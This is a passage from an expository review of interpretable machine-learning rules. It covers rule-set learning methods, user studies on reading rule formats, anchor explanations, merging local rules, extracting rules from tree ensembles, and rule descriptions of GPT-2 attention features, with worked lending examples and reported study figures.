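The refusal rule makes the set longer and adds clashes and errors, but it gives 12 kinds of refused applicant a rule of their own. Whether the program keeps the rule depends on the weights given to these effects. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose weights that gave accurate predictions on a small part of the data, subject to limits such as a maximum of 15 rules.

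Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so the program uses a search guaranteed to reach, on average, about two fifths of the best possible score. This guarantee means little because the formula subtracts each penalty from a large constant to keep every term positive. With equal weights, an empty rule set would easily reach that score, since it has no penalties.

The experiments are better evidence that the terms work. On records of about 150,000 patients, removing the two overlap terms raised the overlap measure from 0.09 to 0.16 and left predictive performance almost unchanged. Removing the two terms for brevity more than doubled the average rule length, from 3.2 to 6.9 conditions, and raised performance from 61.2 to 63.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50. A random forest, which combines many trees and is much harder to read, scored 63.9, so keeping the rules short accounted for most of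 the gap between the full method and the forest.

Lakkaraju and colleagues describe their rules as independent. Each rule has to be accurate by itself and states all its conditions, so a doctor can assess it without reading the others. But when a patient matches more than one rule, a tie-break can override one of them. In their example, a 65-year-old smoker can match one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes.

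Overlap between rules with the same outcome matters less because it can't change a prediction. Removing it completely would give the lender seven rules instead of three, so f₃ often conflicts with f₁ and f₂.

### Reading a set and reading a list

In the study of 47 Stanford students, participants described diseases far more accurately from a rule set than from a list, and they were also faster. Correct descriptions took an average of 113 seconds and 31 words with the set, and 397 seconds and 121 words with the list. True/false questions took 28 seconds with the set and 36 with the list. The 397-second average is rough because it includes only descriptions that both graders accepted, which would be about eight if half the students saw the list and each wrote two descriptions.

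Students mostly described rule sets and rule lists the same way, as collections of separate conditions. This is roughly right for a set but wrong for a list. Students often forgot that a rule in a list applies only if the earlier ones fail. Designers who use lists can't assume that the word "else" will make readers consider the earlier rules.

The study doesn't show how much of the difference the format caused. The set and the list came from different learning programs, so they were different models, and the list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. The grading may also have favoured the set. A complete description of lung cancer patients might have to exclude some who also match a diabetes rule, but the grading guidelines in the paper don't mention tie-breaks. A cleaner test would present one model in both formats.

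### Tables, trees or text?

Yuan and colleagues summarise three older studies that disagree about which format is best. In the 2011 study by Huysmans and others, people did better with decision tables than with trees or lists. In another, people followed investment strategies better with trees than with tables. In the third, structured if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action.

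These results are compatible if different tasks suit different formats. A reader can easily follow a tree from facts to an outcome, but someone who starts from the outcome has to search all the branches. A table makes it easy to compare combinations of facts, which helps readers check statements about a model or decide whether two models are equivalent, as Huysmans's participants had to do.

The rules can also take a different logical form without changing any decision. The lender could replace its three approval rules with eight requirements, all of which an applicant must meet. One would be "high income, high savings or a guarantor", and another "no missed payments, two years in the job or a small loan". This version is much longer, but a single unmet requirement fully explains a refusal. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019)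 studied which equivalent forms suit people. Computer scientists developed many of these forms to speed up machine reasoning. Booth and colleagues applied them to explanations from programs that made decisions about highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks.

### Lining up the features

A simpler change is to give each feature its own column. In ordinary text, a condition on income may come first in one rule and third in the next, so a reader has to search every line for it. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, tested this with 18 rules that covered eight features and had at most three conditions each. They learned the rules from diabetes data but renamed the features after minerals, because people in a pilot study had guessed the answers from general knowledge.

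The study recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. One group saw plain text and took about 40 seconds per question. The other three groups saw the features in columns, with the values shown as words, coloured cells or both.

| Type of question | Words in columns | Coloured cells in columns | Both in columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a feature to an outcome | 18.4 s faster | 19.4 s faster | 18.6 s faster |
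| From an outcome to a feature | 7.4 s faster | 11.5 s faster | 9.9 s faster |

Average accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. Most of the time saved came from the columns, and colour saved a few more seconds at most. The total time saved is large, given that the rules themselves did not change.

However, the questions only required people to find and count rules. One asked for the most common prediction among rules that matched a person with high calcium. Rule sets don't normally make predictions by counting rules this way, so the study shows that columns help people find relevant rules, but not that they help people predict the model's output.

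### Capping the total size

Better layouts make 18 rules easier to search, but some researchers prefer methods that learn fewer rules. Dash and colleagues' program looks for the rule set with the fewest errors within a strict size limit. They define size as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions, so the lender's policy, with 3 rules and 6 conditions, has a size of 9.

It can't simply try every rule. Each yes/no feature can be required, forbidden or left out, so 20 features allow 3²⁰ − 1 rules, or about 3.5 billion. Column generation avoids listing them all. The program starts with a few rules and solves an easier version of the problem, in which it may select a fraction of a rule. The solution gives each positive case a price, which reflects how much it would help to cover that case, and gives each unit of size a price λ. A second search then looks for a missing rule that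 makes this quantity negative:

negative cases covered − total price of positive cases covered + λ × size of the rule

Suppose a rule with two conditions covers 4 negative cases and positive cases with a total weight of 10. Its size is 3, so if λ is 1 the result is 4 − 10 + 3 = −3, and the program adds the rule. When no missing rule gives a negative result, the program has solved the easier version, and the error of that solution is a lower limit on the error of any real rule set of the permitted size. The program then chooses whole rules from those it has generated. On large datasets it usually runs out of time before proving how close it is to the best answer.

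On data from a bank's marketing campaign, column generation was right 90.0 per cent of the time with an average rule-set size of 9.9. RIPPER, an older program designed for accuracy, scored 89.9 per cent with an average size of 56.4. Small rule sets easily do well on this data, since another method scored 89.7 per cent with an average size of 2.1, or about one rule with one condition. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, column generation scored 85.3 per cent with a size of 93, while the two methods that kept the size below 12 scored less than 81 per cent.

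Credit data seem closer to the marketing example. In *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021), Qiao, Wang and Lin train a small neural network, DR-Net, whose first layer consists of rules and whose second layer joins them with "or". A penalty on size removes conditions and whole rules during training. They compare DR-Net with other methods on home-equity loan data.

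| Method | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Column generation | 3.4 | 68.7% |
| DR-Net | 13.8 | 69.7% |
| RIPPER | 72.8 | 69.7% |
| Ordinary deep network | No comparable measure | 70.6% |

The standard errors range from about 1 to 3.5 points, so the differences could be due to chance. A lender with data like these could probably use a very short rule set without losing much accuracy.

Yu and colleagues use a SAT solver to find the smallest rule set that classifies all the training data correctly. They try size 1, then size 2, and so on until one works. For each size, the solver fills that many slots with conditions and outcomes, where an outcome marks the end of a rule, and tracks which cases match. Perfect rule sets are slow to find and can be large, so Yu and colleagues also allow some errors in exchange for a smaller set.

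In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, the setting that produced the smallest rule sets gave an average size of 4.18, compared with 35.14 for RIPPER. On the datasets that every program could handle, the small sets were 67.4 per cent accurate and RIPPER's were 80.5 per cent accurate, although Yu and colleagues call the two comparable. More than 400 of the small sets gave the same answer for every case. Such a set is easy to read, but a lender couldn't use it to decide which applicants to accept.

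A limit on size also doesn't determine how many rules there are or how long each one is. A size of nine allows either the lender's three short rules or a single rule with eight conditions. The limit restricts how much there is to read, but rules can still conflict and refusals can still be hard to explain.

### Giving names to parts of rules

Another way to shorten a rule set is to name a combination of conditions that occurs in several rules. Suppose a lender calls applicants "secure" if they have high savings or a guarantor. It approves secure applicants who have a clean record and a small loan, and secure applicants who have a high income and two years in the job. The lender needs two rules with three conditions each, plus a definition with two. Without the name, it would need four rules with 12 conditions in total.

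The saving grows quickly when a rule uses several such names. A rule that requires three concepts, each of which can be met in four ways, replaces 4³ = 64 rules, while the definitions contain only 12 conditions.

The reader then has to learn or look up each definition, which slowed people down in the alien experiments, where participants had only just met the concepts. A clerk who uses "secure" every day might memorize the definition, but an applicant reading one refusal letter has no time to do so. The applicant might also assume that a steady job makes someone secure.

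Names also make refusals harder to interpret. "Not secure" means low savings and no guarantor, so a reader has to turn the "or" in the definition of "secure" into an "and". If the lender changes the definition, both approval rules change even though their wording stays the same.

### Letting readers edit the rules

In some recent work, readers can edit the rules. In *Editable XAI* (2026), Chen, Bai and colleagues used decision trees to explain neural networks that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Their 43 participants first studied a guideline rule for each topic. Fifteen could then only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with a program that suggested better thresholds or a new arrangement. The edits changed the network as well as the explanation. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's output while looking at the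 tree.

| Topic | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to active learning, since people tend to remember what they have produced themselves. But the editors also had an easier model to predict, because it was much closer to what they had just studied. The researchers had deliberately trained the original networks on data that did not fit the guideline rules, so a tree in the read-only group was on average 13.7 edits away from the guideline, while one edited by hand was only 3.1 edits away. Showing the edited trees to people who had not edited them would help separate the two explanations.

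In the read-only results for house prices, seeing the tree hardly helped. People scored 61.6 per cent without it and 61.9 per cent with it, although the trees for this topic matched the networks in about 97 per cent of cases. Some may have trusted their own judgement over the rules. One participant objected that extra bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high".

Editing also changed the models' accuracy. On data like those used to train the original networks, the read-only models were 78.9 per cent accurate, those edited by hand 59.8 per cent and those edited with suggestions 69.9 per cent. On data that fitted the guideline, the figures were 49.5, 71.4 and 75.7 per cent respectively. A bank that let its loan officers edit the rules would probably get a model whose decisions they could predict more easily, but the model's accuracy would depend on whether their beliefs about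 borrowers were right.

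## Can many short local rules be merged into an explanation of a whole model?

A bank with an accurate neural network may not want to replace it with a small rule set. It can still explain each of the network's decisions with a separate short rule, and could then collect these rules to try to explain the whole network.

### Fitting a rule to one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that finds such a rule for any model a computer can run. An anchor is a rule that fits a particular case and nearly guarantees the model's output. If a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the rating is positive". In symbols, a rule A that holds for a case x is an anchor if

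P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ,

where f is the model, z is a randomly altered version of x, and τ is a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. An anchor is therefore a looser kind of sufficient reason, because up to one altered case in 20 may get a different output.

The method builds the rule one condition at a time. Suppose the bank's network follows the lender's three approval rules exactly, and all 64 kinds of applicant are equally common. One approved applicant has a high income, no missed payments, high savings, a new job, no guarantor and a small loan. With no conditions, the rule has a precision of 58 per cent, the share of all applicants the network approves. Adding "high income" raises the precision to 72 per cent. Then adding "no missed payments" raises it to 100 per cent, and the search stops. In practice, the computer estimates these percentages by holding the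 rule's conditions fixed, changing everything else at random and running the network on the results.

Adding conditions one at a time can produce a longer rule than necessary. "High savings" also gives a precision of 72 per cent, but if the search starts there, no second condition raises the precision above 81 per cent. The search would end with "high income, no missed payments and high savings", which covers 8 kinds of applicant instead of 16. To avoid this, Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten candidate rules at each step and choose the anchor with the widest coverage.

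Real anchors can be just as short. For a model that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly, one anchor for a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

### Do anchors help people predict a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first looked at ten of a model's predictions, then saw one explanation, then two. After each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. The researchers asked them to predict only if they were very confident; otherwise they could answer "I don't know". One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. In the table, the last column is the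 product of the other two.

| | Cases answered | Right when answered | Right, out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Income, two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% |
| Rearrest, no explanation | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

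With one anchor, students were almost always right when they answered, and they took less than half as long as they had without explanations. But they answered far fewer questions, so they correctly predicted no more cases than before, and on the rearrest data fewer than half as many. They seem mainly to have learned when not to guess. That is useful, since without explanations they had been wrong on 36 per cent of the income cases, but it is less than understanding the model. Students who saw two explanations from LIME, a method that gives each important feature a weight, correctly predicted about 71 per cent of the income cases, more than those who saw two anchors.

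Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to answer every case. They also chose cases on which the model was wrong half the time, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. Each participant predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the researchers measured the change. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, covering anchors and four other kinds of explanation. The first two rows below divide the anchor responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of task.

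| | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with anchors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.7 points | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Income data | 70.7% | +5.0 points | −3.6 to +13.6 |
| Predicting new cases | 69.7% | +0.9 points | −9.6 to +11.3 |
| Predicting an altered case | 63.1% | +5.7 points | −2.3 to +13.6 |

None of these gains is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that anchors are useless. It had only about four tests for each combination of data and explanation, and every row is consistent with a gain of ten points. LIME did produce a significant gain of 11.3 points on the income data.

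The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Ribeiro and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that people chose to answer. An anchor doesn't help with cases it doesn't cover, and Hase and Bansal made people answer those too. Their participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted new cases from memory. For a similar network on the same income data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that an anchor covered 7.6 per cent of cases on average. If 16 such anchors overlapped only by chance, they would cover 1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁶, or about 72 per cent of cases, but a participant would have to remember all 16.

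Even a reader with the anchor in view can apply it to the wrong case. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the rating of an altered sentence that began "A teary film". The anchor no longer applied because "bittersweet" had been removed. The rating changed to negative, but participants could not have inferred this from the anchor, which is a sufficient but not necessary condition for a positive rating. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 participants answered correctly.

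### Collecting the rules

An anchor can leave out rare exceptions, and these start to matter when rules for different cases meet. Suppose only one applicant in 20 has a guarantor, while the other facts are still evenly split. The network refuses someone with a low income and low savings. The rule "low income and low savings, so refuse" has a precision of

1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%,

because only people with both a guarantor and a small loan escape it. That is above the threshold, so the search can stop. Another applicant gets a loan through the guarantor rule, with the anchor "a guarantor and a small loan, so approve". The two anchors now disagree about anyone with a low income, low savings, a guarantor and a small loan.

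Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare, and here fewer than one applicant in 100 meets both rules. They suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold. At a threshold of 98 per cent, the refusal rule would have to include "no guarantor", which would make the rule longer but remove the conflict. At the lower threshold, though, the refusal rule is wrong about every applicant who meets both rules, and these applicants could get a loan only through a guarantor.

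For text, the method tests each anchor on altered versions of a single sentence, made by replacing words with similar ones of the same grammatical type. An anchor consisting of "not" and "bad" can have high precision among sentences that resemble "This movie is not bad", but it may still fail on "It is not only dull but bad", which also contains both words. If someone adds this anchor to a collection of general rules, its stated precision may not hold.

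A collection also leaves many cases unexplained, because it has no default outcome for cases that no anchor covers. In tests with three datasets and three kinds of model, the average anchor covered between 1.1 and 28.6 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and model. Choosing anchors that complement each other makes the total coverage much higher. On the rearrest data, a single anchor for one model covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way together covered about half.

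Cases near the boundary between two outcomes are the hardest to cover. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the income model gave a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age group, education and type of work. Few other people meet all nine, so this rule would explain little besides his own case if it were added to the collection.

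### Measuring a union of rules

People often generalise from a few explanations without checking whether the generalisation holds. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) proposed testing such generalisations with rules that describe explanations instead of outputs. In one example, a model judges whether film reviews are positive, and a method called SHAP scores how far each word pushed the judgement up or down. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48. A reader might conclude that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48, but only 3.1 per cent of them did. For the rule to hold about 90 per cent of the time, it would have to allow any score above −0.01.

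Each rule has a test that determines which words it applies to and a range for those words' scores. Rules combine into a "rule union", which needs a way to choose a range when two rules apply to the same word. In precedence mode, the higher-ranked rule supplies the range. In intersection mode, the score must fall within both ranges.

For example, one rule might give verbs a range of −0.4 to 0.4, and another might give strongly positive words a range of 0.3 to 1. Suppose a text of 100 words has 20 verbs and 10 strongly positive words, with 4 words in both groups. The union of the two rules applies to 20 + 10 − 4 = 26 words, so its coverage is 26 per cent. Its validity is the share of those 26 words whose scores fall in the predicted range. Suppose the scores fall in the range for 15 of the 16 verbs that aren't strongly positive and 5 of the 6 strongly positive words that aren't verbs, and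 the four shared words have scores of 0.1, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Treatment of the shared words | Their range | Shared words in range | Validity of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb rule first | −0.4 to 0.4 | 2 | 22/26 = 85% |
| Positive-word rule first | 0.3 to 1 | 3 | 23/26 = 88% |
| Intersection | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | 21/26 = 81% |

The intersection can never be more valid than the other two, since a score has to satisfy both rules, but its prediction is more exact. Zhou and colleagues call this exactness sharpness and measure it, roughly, as the share of all words' scores that fall outside the predicted range. They need this measure because a rule that allowed every possible score would be perfectly valid.

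For the film-review model, Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules about groups such as negations, names and strongly positive words. On new sentences, the combined rules had a coverage of 100 per cent, a validity of 89.4 per cent and a sharpness of 26.2 per cent. The validity is less impressive than it looks, because the rules predict such wide ranges that a score taken from a random word would fall in the right range about 74 per cent of the time.

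The nine rules were still much more useful than many narrow ones. Writing a separate rule for each word in 30 explained sentences produced more than 500 rules, which covered less than 60 per cent of the words in new text. For a second model, which detected whether two questions meant the same thing, 11 general rules had a validity of 90.0 per cent. More than 2,000 single-word rules with about the same sharpness had a validity of 84.4 per cent and missed almost a fifth of the words. The general rules were short because the researchers could use categories they already understood. They spent about three hours writing each union.

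### Merging rules automatically

A program can also merge local rules, but this involves some guessing. Suppose one decision yields the rule "income above 60,000, no missed payments and a large loan, so approve", and another yields "income above 40,000, no missed payments and a small loan, so approve". A natural merger is "income above 40,000 and no missed payments, so approve". This is shorter than either rule, but it also covers someone who earns 50,000 and wants a large loan, whom neither original rule covered. The program has to run the model on such cases to check the merged rule. If two rules conflict, the program can instead narrow the less reliable one, which usually makes that rule longer.

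*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reports an early test of merging. The researchers fitted a local rule to every example in a dataset, removed duplicates and merged the rest step by step. With one of the two local methods they tried, the number of rules fell from about 600 to about 50 with comparable fidelity, though 50 is still far more than the lender's three.

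The box-based method in *CFIRE* starts with a list of the features that mattered to each decision. It finds features that often matter together and draws the smallest box around the cases they explain. If the box contains too many cases with another outcome, a decision tree splits it. The method then selects a small number of boxes that together cover the cases. *CFIRE* tests the method on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, and compares it with two collections of anchors. One collection was limited to the number of rules CFIRE used, and the other had no limit. The table gives average F1 scores, measured against the networks' own predictions, with the average number of rules in brackets.

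| Data | CFIRE | Anchors, same limit | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.86 (14.0) | 0.56 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Spam email | 0.87 (9.2) | 0.45 (8.7) | 0.76 (21.7) |
| Wine | 0.66 (4.3) | 0.50 (4.3) | 0.87 (10.4) |

On the credit data, merging cut the number of rules by about four fifths, with a small loss in F1. On the wine data, the shorter set was much less faithful. The limited collections of anchors were inadequate for 564 of the 700 networks, either because some outcome had no rule or because the rules did no better than chance. Without a limit, the number fell to 65, but the collections were 2.2 times as large on average. CFIRE failed for 13 networks.

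The merged rules also depend on which method supplied the local explanations. For a network that predicted whether people would give blood, explanations from LIME led to a rule for donors based on how recently they had last given and how much they had given in total. With a different method, the rule for donors used only the total amount, and recency appeared in the rule for non-donors. The two rule sets had almost the same F1 score (0.899 and 0.895). So understanding one of them perfectly isn't enough to conclude that the network uses recency to identify donors.

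### Extracting rules from many trees

Some opaque models already contain rules, such as random forests, where every path through every tree is a rule. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that one tree with five levels of questions contains more than 25 rules, so a hundred such trees contain thousands. Extraction programs therefore have to select a small subset of the rules.

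*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes how one of these programs, inTrees, selects rules. It removes redundant conditions from the paths, then repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties in favor of wide coverage and short rules. After each pick, it rescores the remaining rules on the cases not yet covered. The result is a rule list with a default. The program calculates errors from the cases' actual outcomes, not from the forest's predictions, so the list may predict well without describing the forest well.

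Some extracted rules are harder to read than their length suggests. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) gives a rule for predicting a high income that has four conditions: working more than 30.5 hours a week, being a husband or wife, having one of seven education levels, and having one of five occupation types. Without "or" inside its conditions, this rule would become 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 rules. Another rule requires the person to work no more than 89.5 hours a week, which is true of nearly everybody.

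The new extraction method in *RCProb* (2026) produced an average of 20.0 rules, compared with 35.8 for a rival method. Its fidelity to the forest was about the same, at 91.6 per cent compared with 90.9. Its rules had 17.3 per cent more conditions each, so part of the reduction came from longer rules. An ordinary decision tree was indistinguishable from the new method in fidelity and number of rules, and took far less time to fit. The new method's advantage was the quality of its probabilities, so an engineer who only wants a short, faithful description might do just as well with the tree.

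The remaining disagreements with the forest can be more or less serious, depending on which cases the rules get wrong. If a bank's model refuses 90 per cent of applicants, the single rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 90 per cent but gets every approval wrong. A reader who wants to know who can get a loan needs the fidelity among approved applicants as well as the overall figure.

### Rules for parts of a language model

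Language models are a harder case because they have no short list of named features. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They studied its attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, had split each head's output into recurring patterns of activity, which researchers also call features. The rules predict when each pattern is active.

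The simplest rules are skip-gram rules, which have two conditions. One pattern, for example, is active when the current word is "then" and "If" appeared earlier. Most patterns have more than one trigger, so their descriptions are unions of such rules. The model's internal vocabulary allows about 604 million pairs of conditions for each pattern. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these to 10,000 candidates and selected the most influential.

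The researchers report that around 100 skip-gram rules per pattern are enough to describe most patterns well. Later layers of the model generally needed more rules and got worse descriptions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers split each into 2,048 patterns. Describing all of them at that rate would take about 29 million rules, and the rules would still not cover the parts of the model that process each word separately.

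Friedman and colleagues' results show that the terms in a union of rules often interact, although they describe one longer union as still "relatively simple to understand because the terms do not interact". One pattern is usually active at the end of a web address, after "://" and "com", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. They found such suppressing words for more than a quarter of the patterns even in the first layer. To know what a skip-gram rule does, a reader then has to check for words that the rule doesn't mention, much like the unwritten exceptions in a rule list. Other patterns depend on how often a word appears, such as one that becomes more active when "games" appears several times.

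The test of fidelity was also fairly easy. Half of the examples were those that activated a pattern most strongly, and the other half were random examples that didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this setup makes near misses unlikely. It also makes active examples far more common than they would be in ordinary text. Suppose a set of rules detects 90 per cent of active cases and wrongly fires on 5 per cent of inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or 95 per cent. If the pattern is active for only 1 per cent of words, the precision is

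(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

### Do people understand the merged rules?

There is very little direct evidence that people can understand merged sets of rules. *CFIRE* takes fewer rules as a sign that a set is easier to understand, and the early merging experiment also measured complexity by counting rules. Zhou and colleagues judged their unions by coverage, validity and sharpness, but they had written the rules themselves and already knew what the categories meant. Friedman and colleagues tested how well their rules predicted the model's activity, but not whether a person could use a hundred of them.

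The closest evidence comes from the students who saw two anchors instead of one. On the income data, they answered more questions, but their precision fell from 100 to 87.4 per cent. Some may have applied a rule to cases it didn't cover, or mixed up the two rules. The study was small and the test cases changed between rounds, so other explanations are possible. The study also didn't test sets of 14 or 50 rules, which are typical sizes after merging.

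People's own ratings are poor evidence of understanding here, as they were in van der Waa and colleagues' diabetes experiment. Hase and Bansal's participants rated anchors for the income data at 5.0 out of 7 for showing why the model reached its prediction. Across all the kinds of explanation, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants who gave higher ratings made better predictions.
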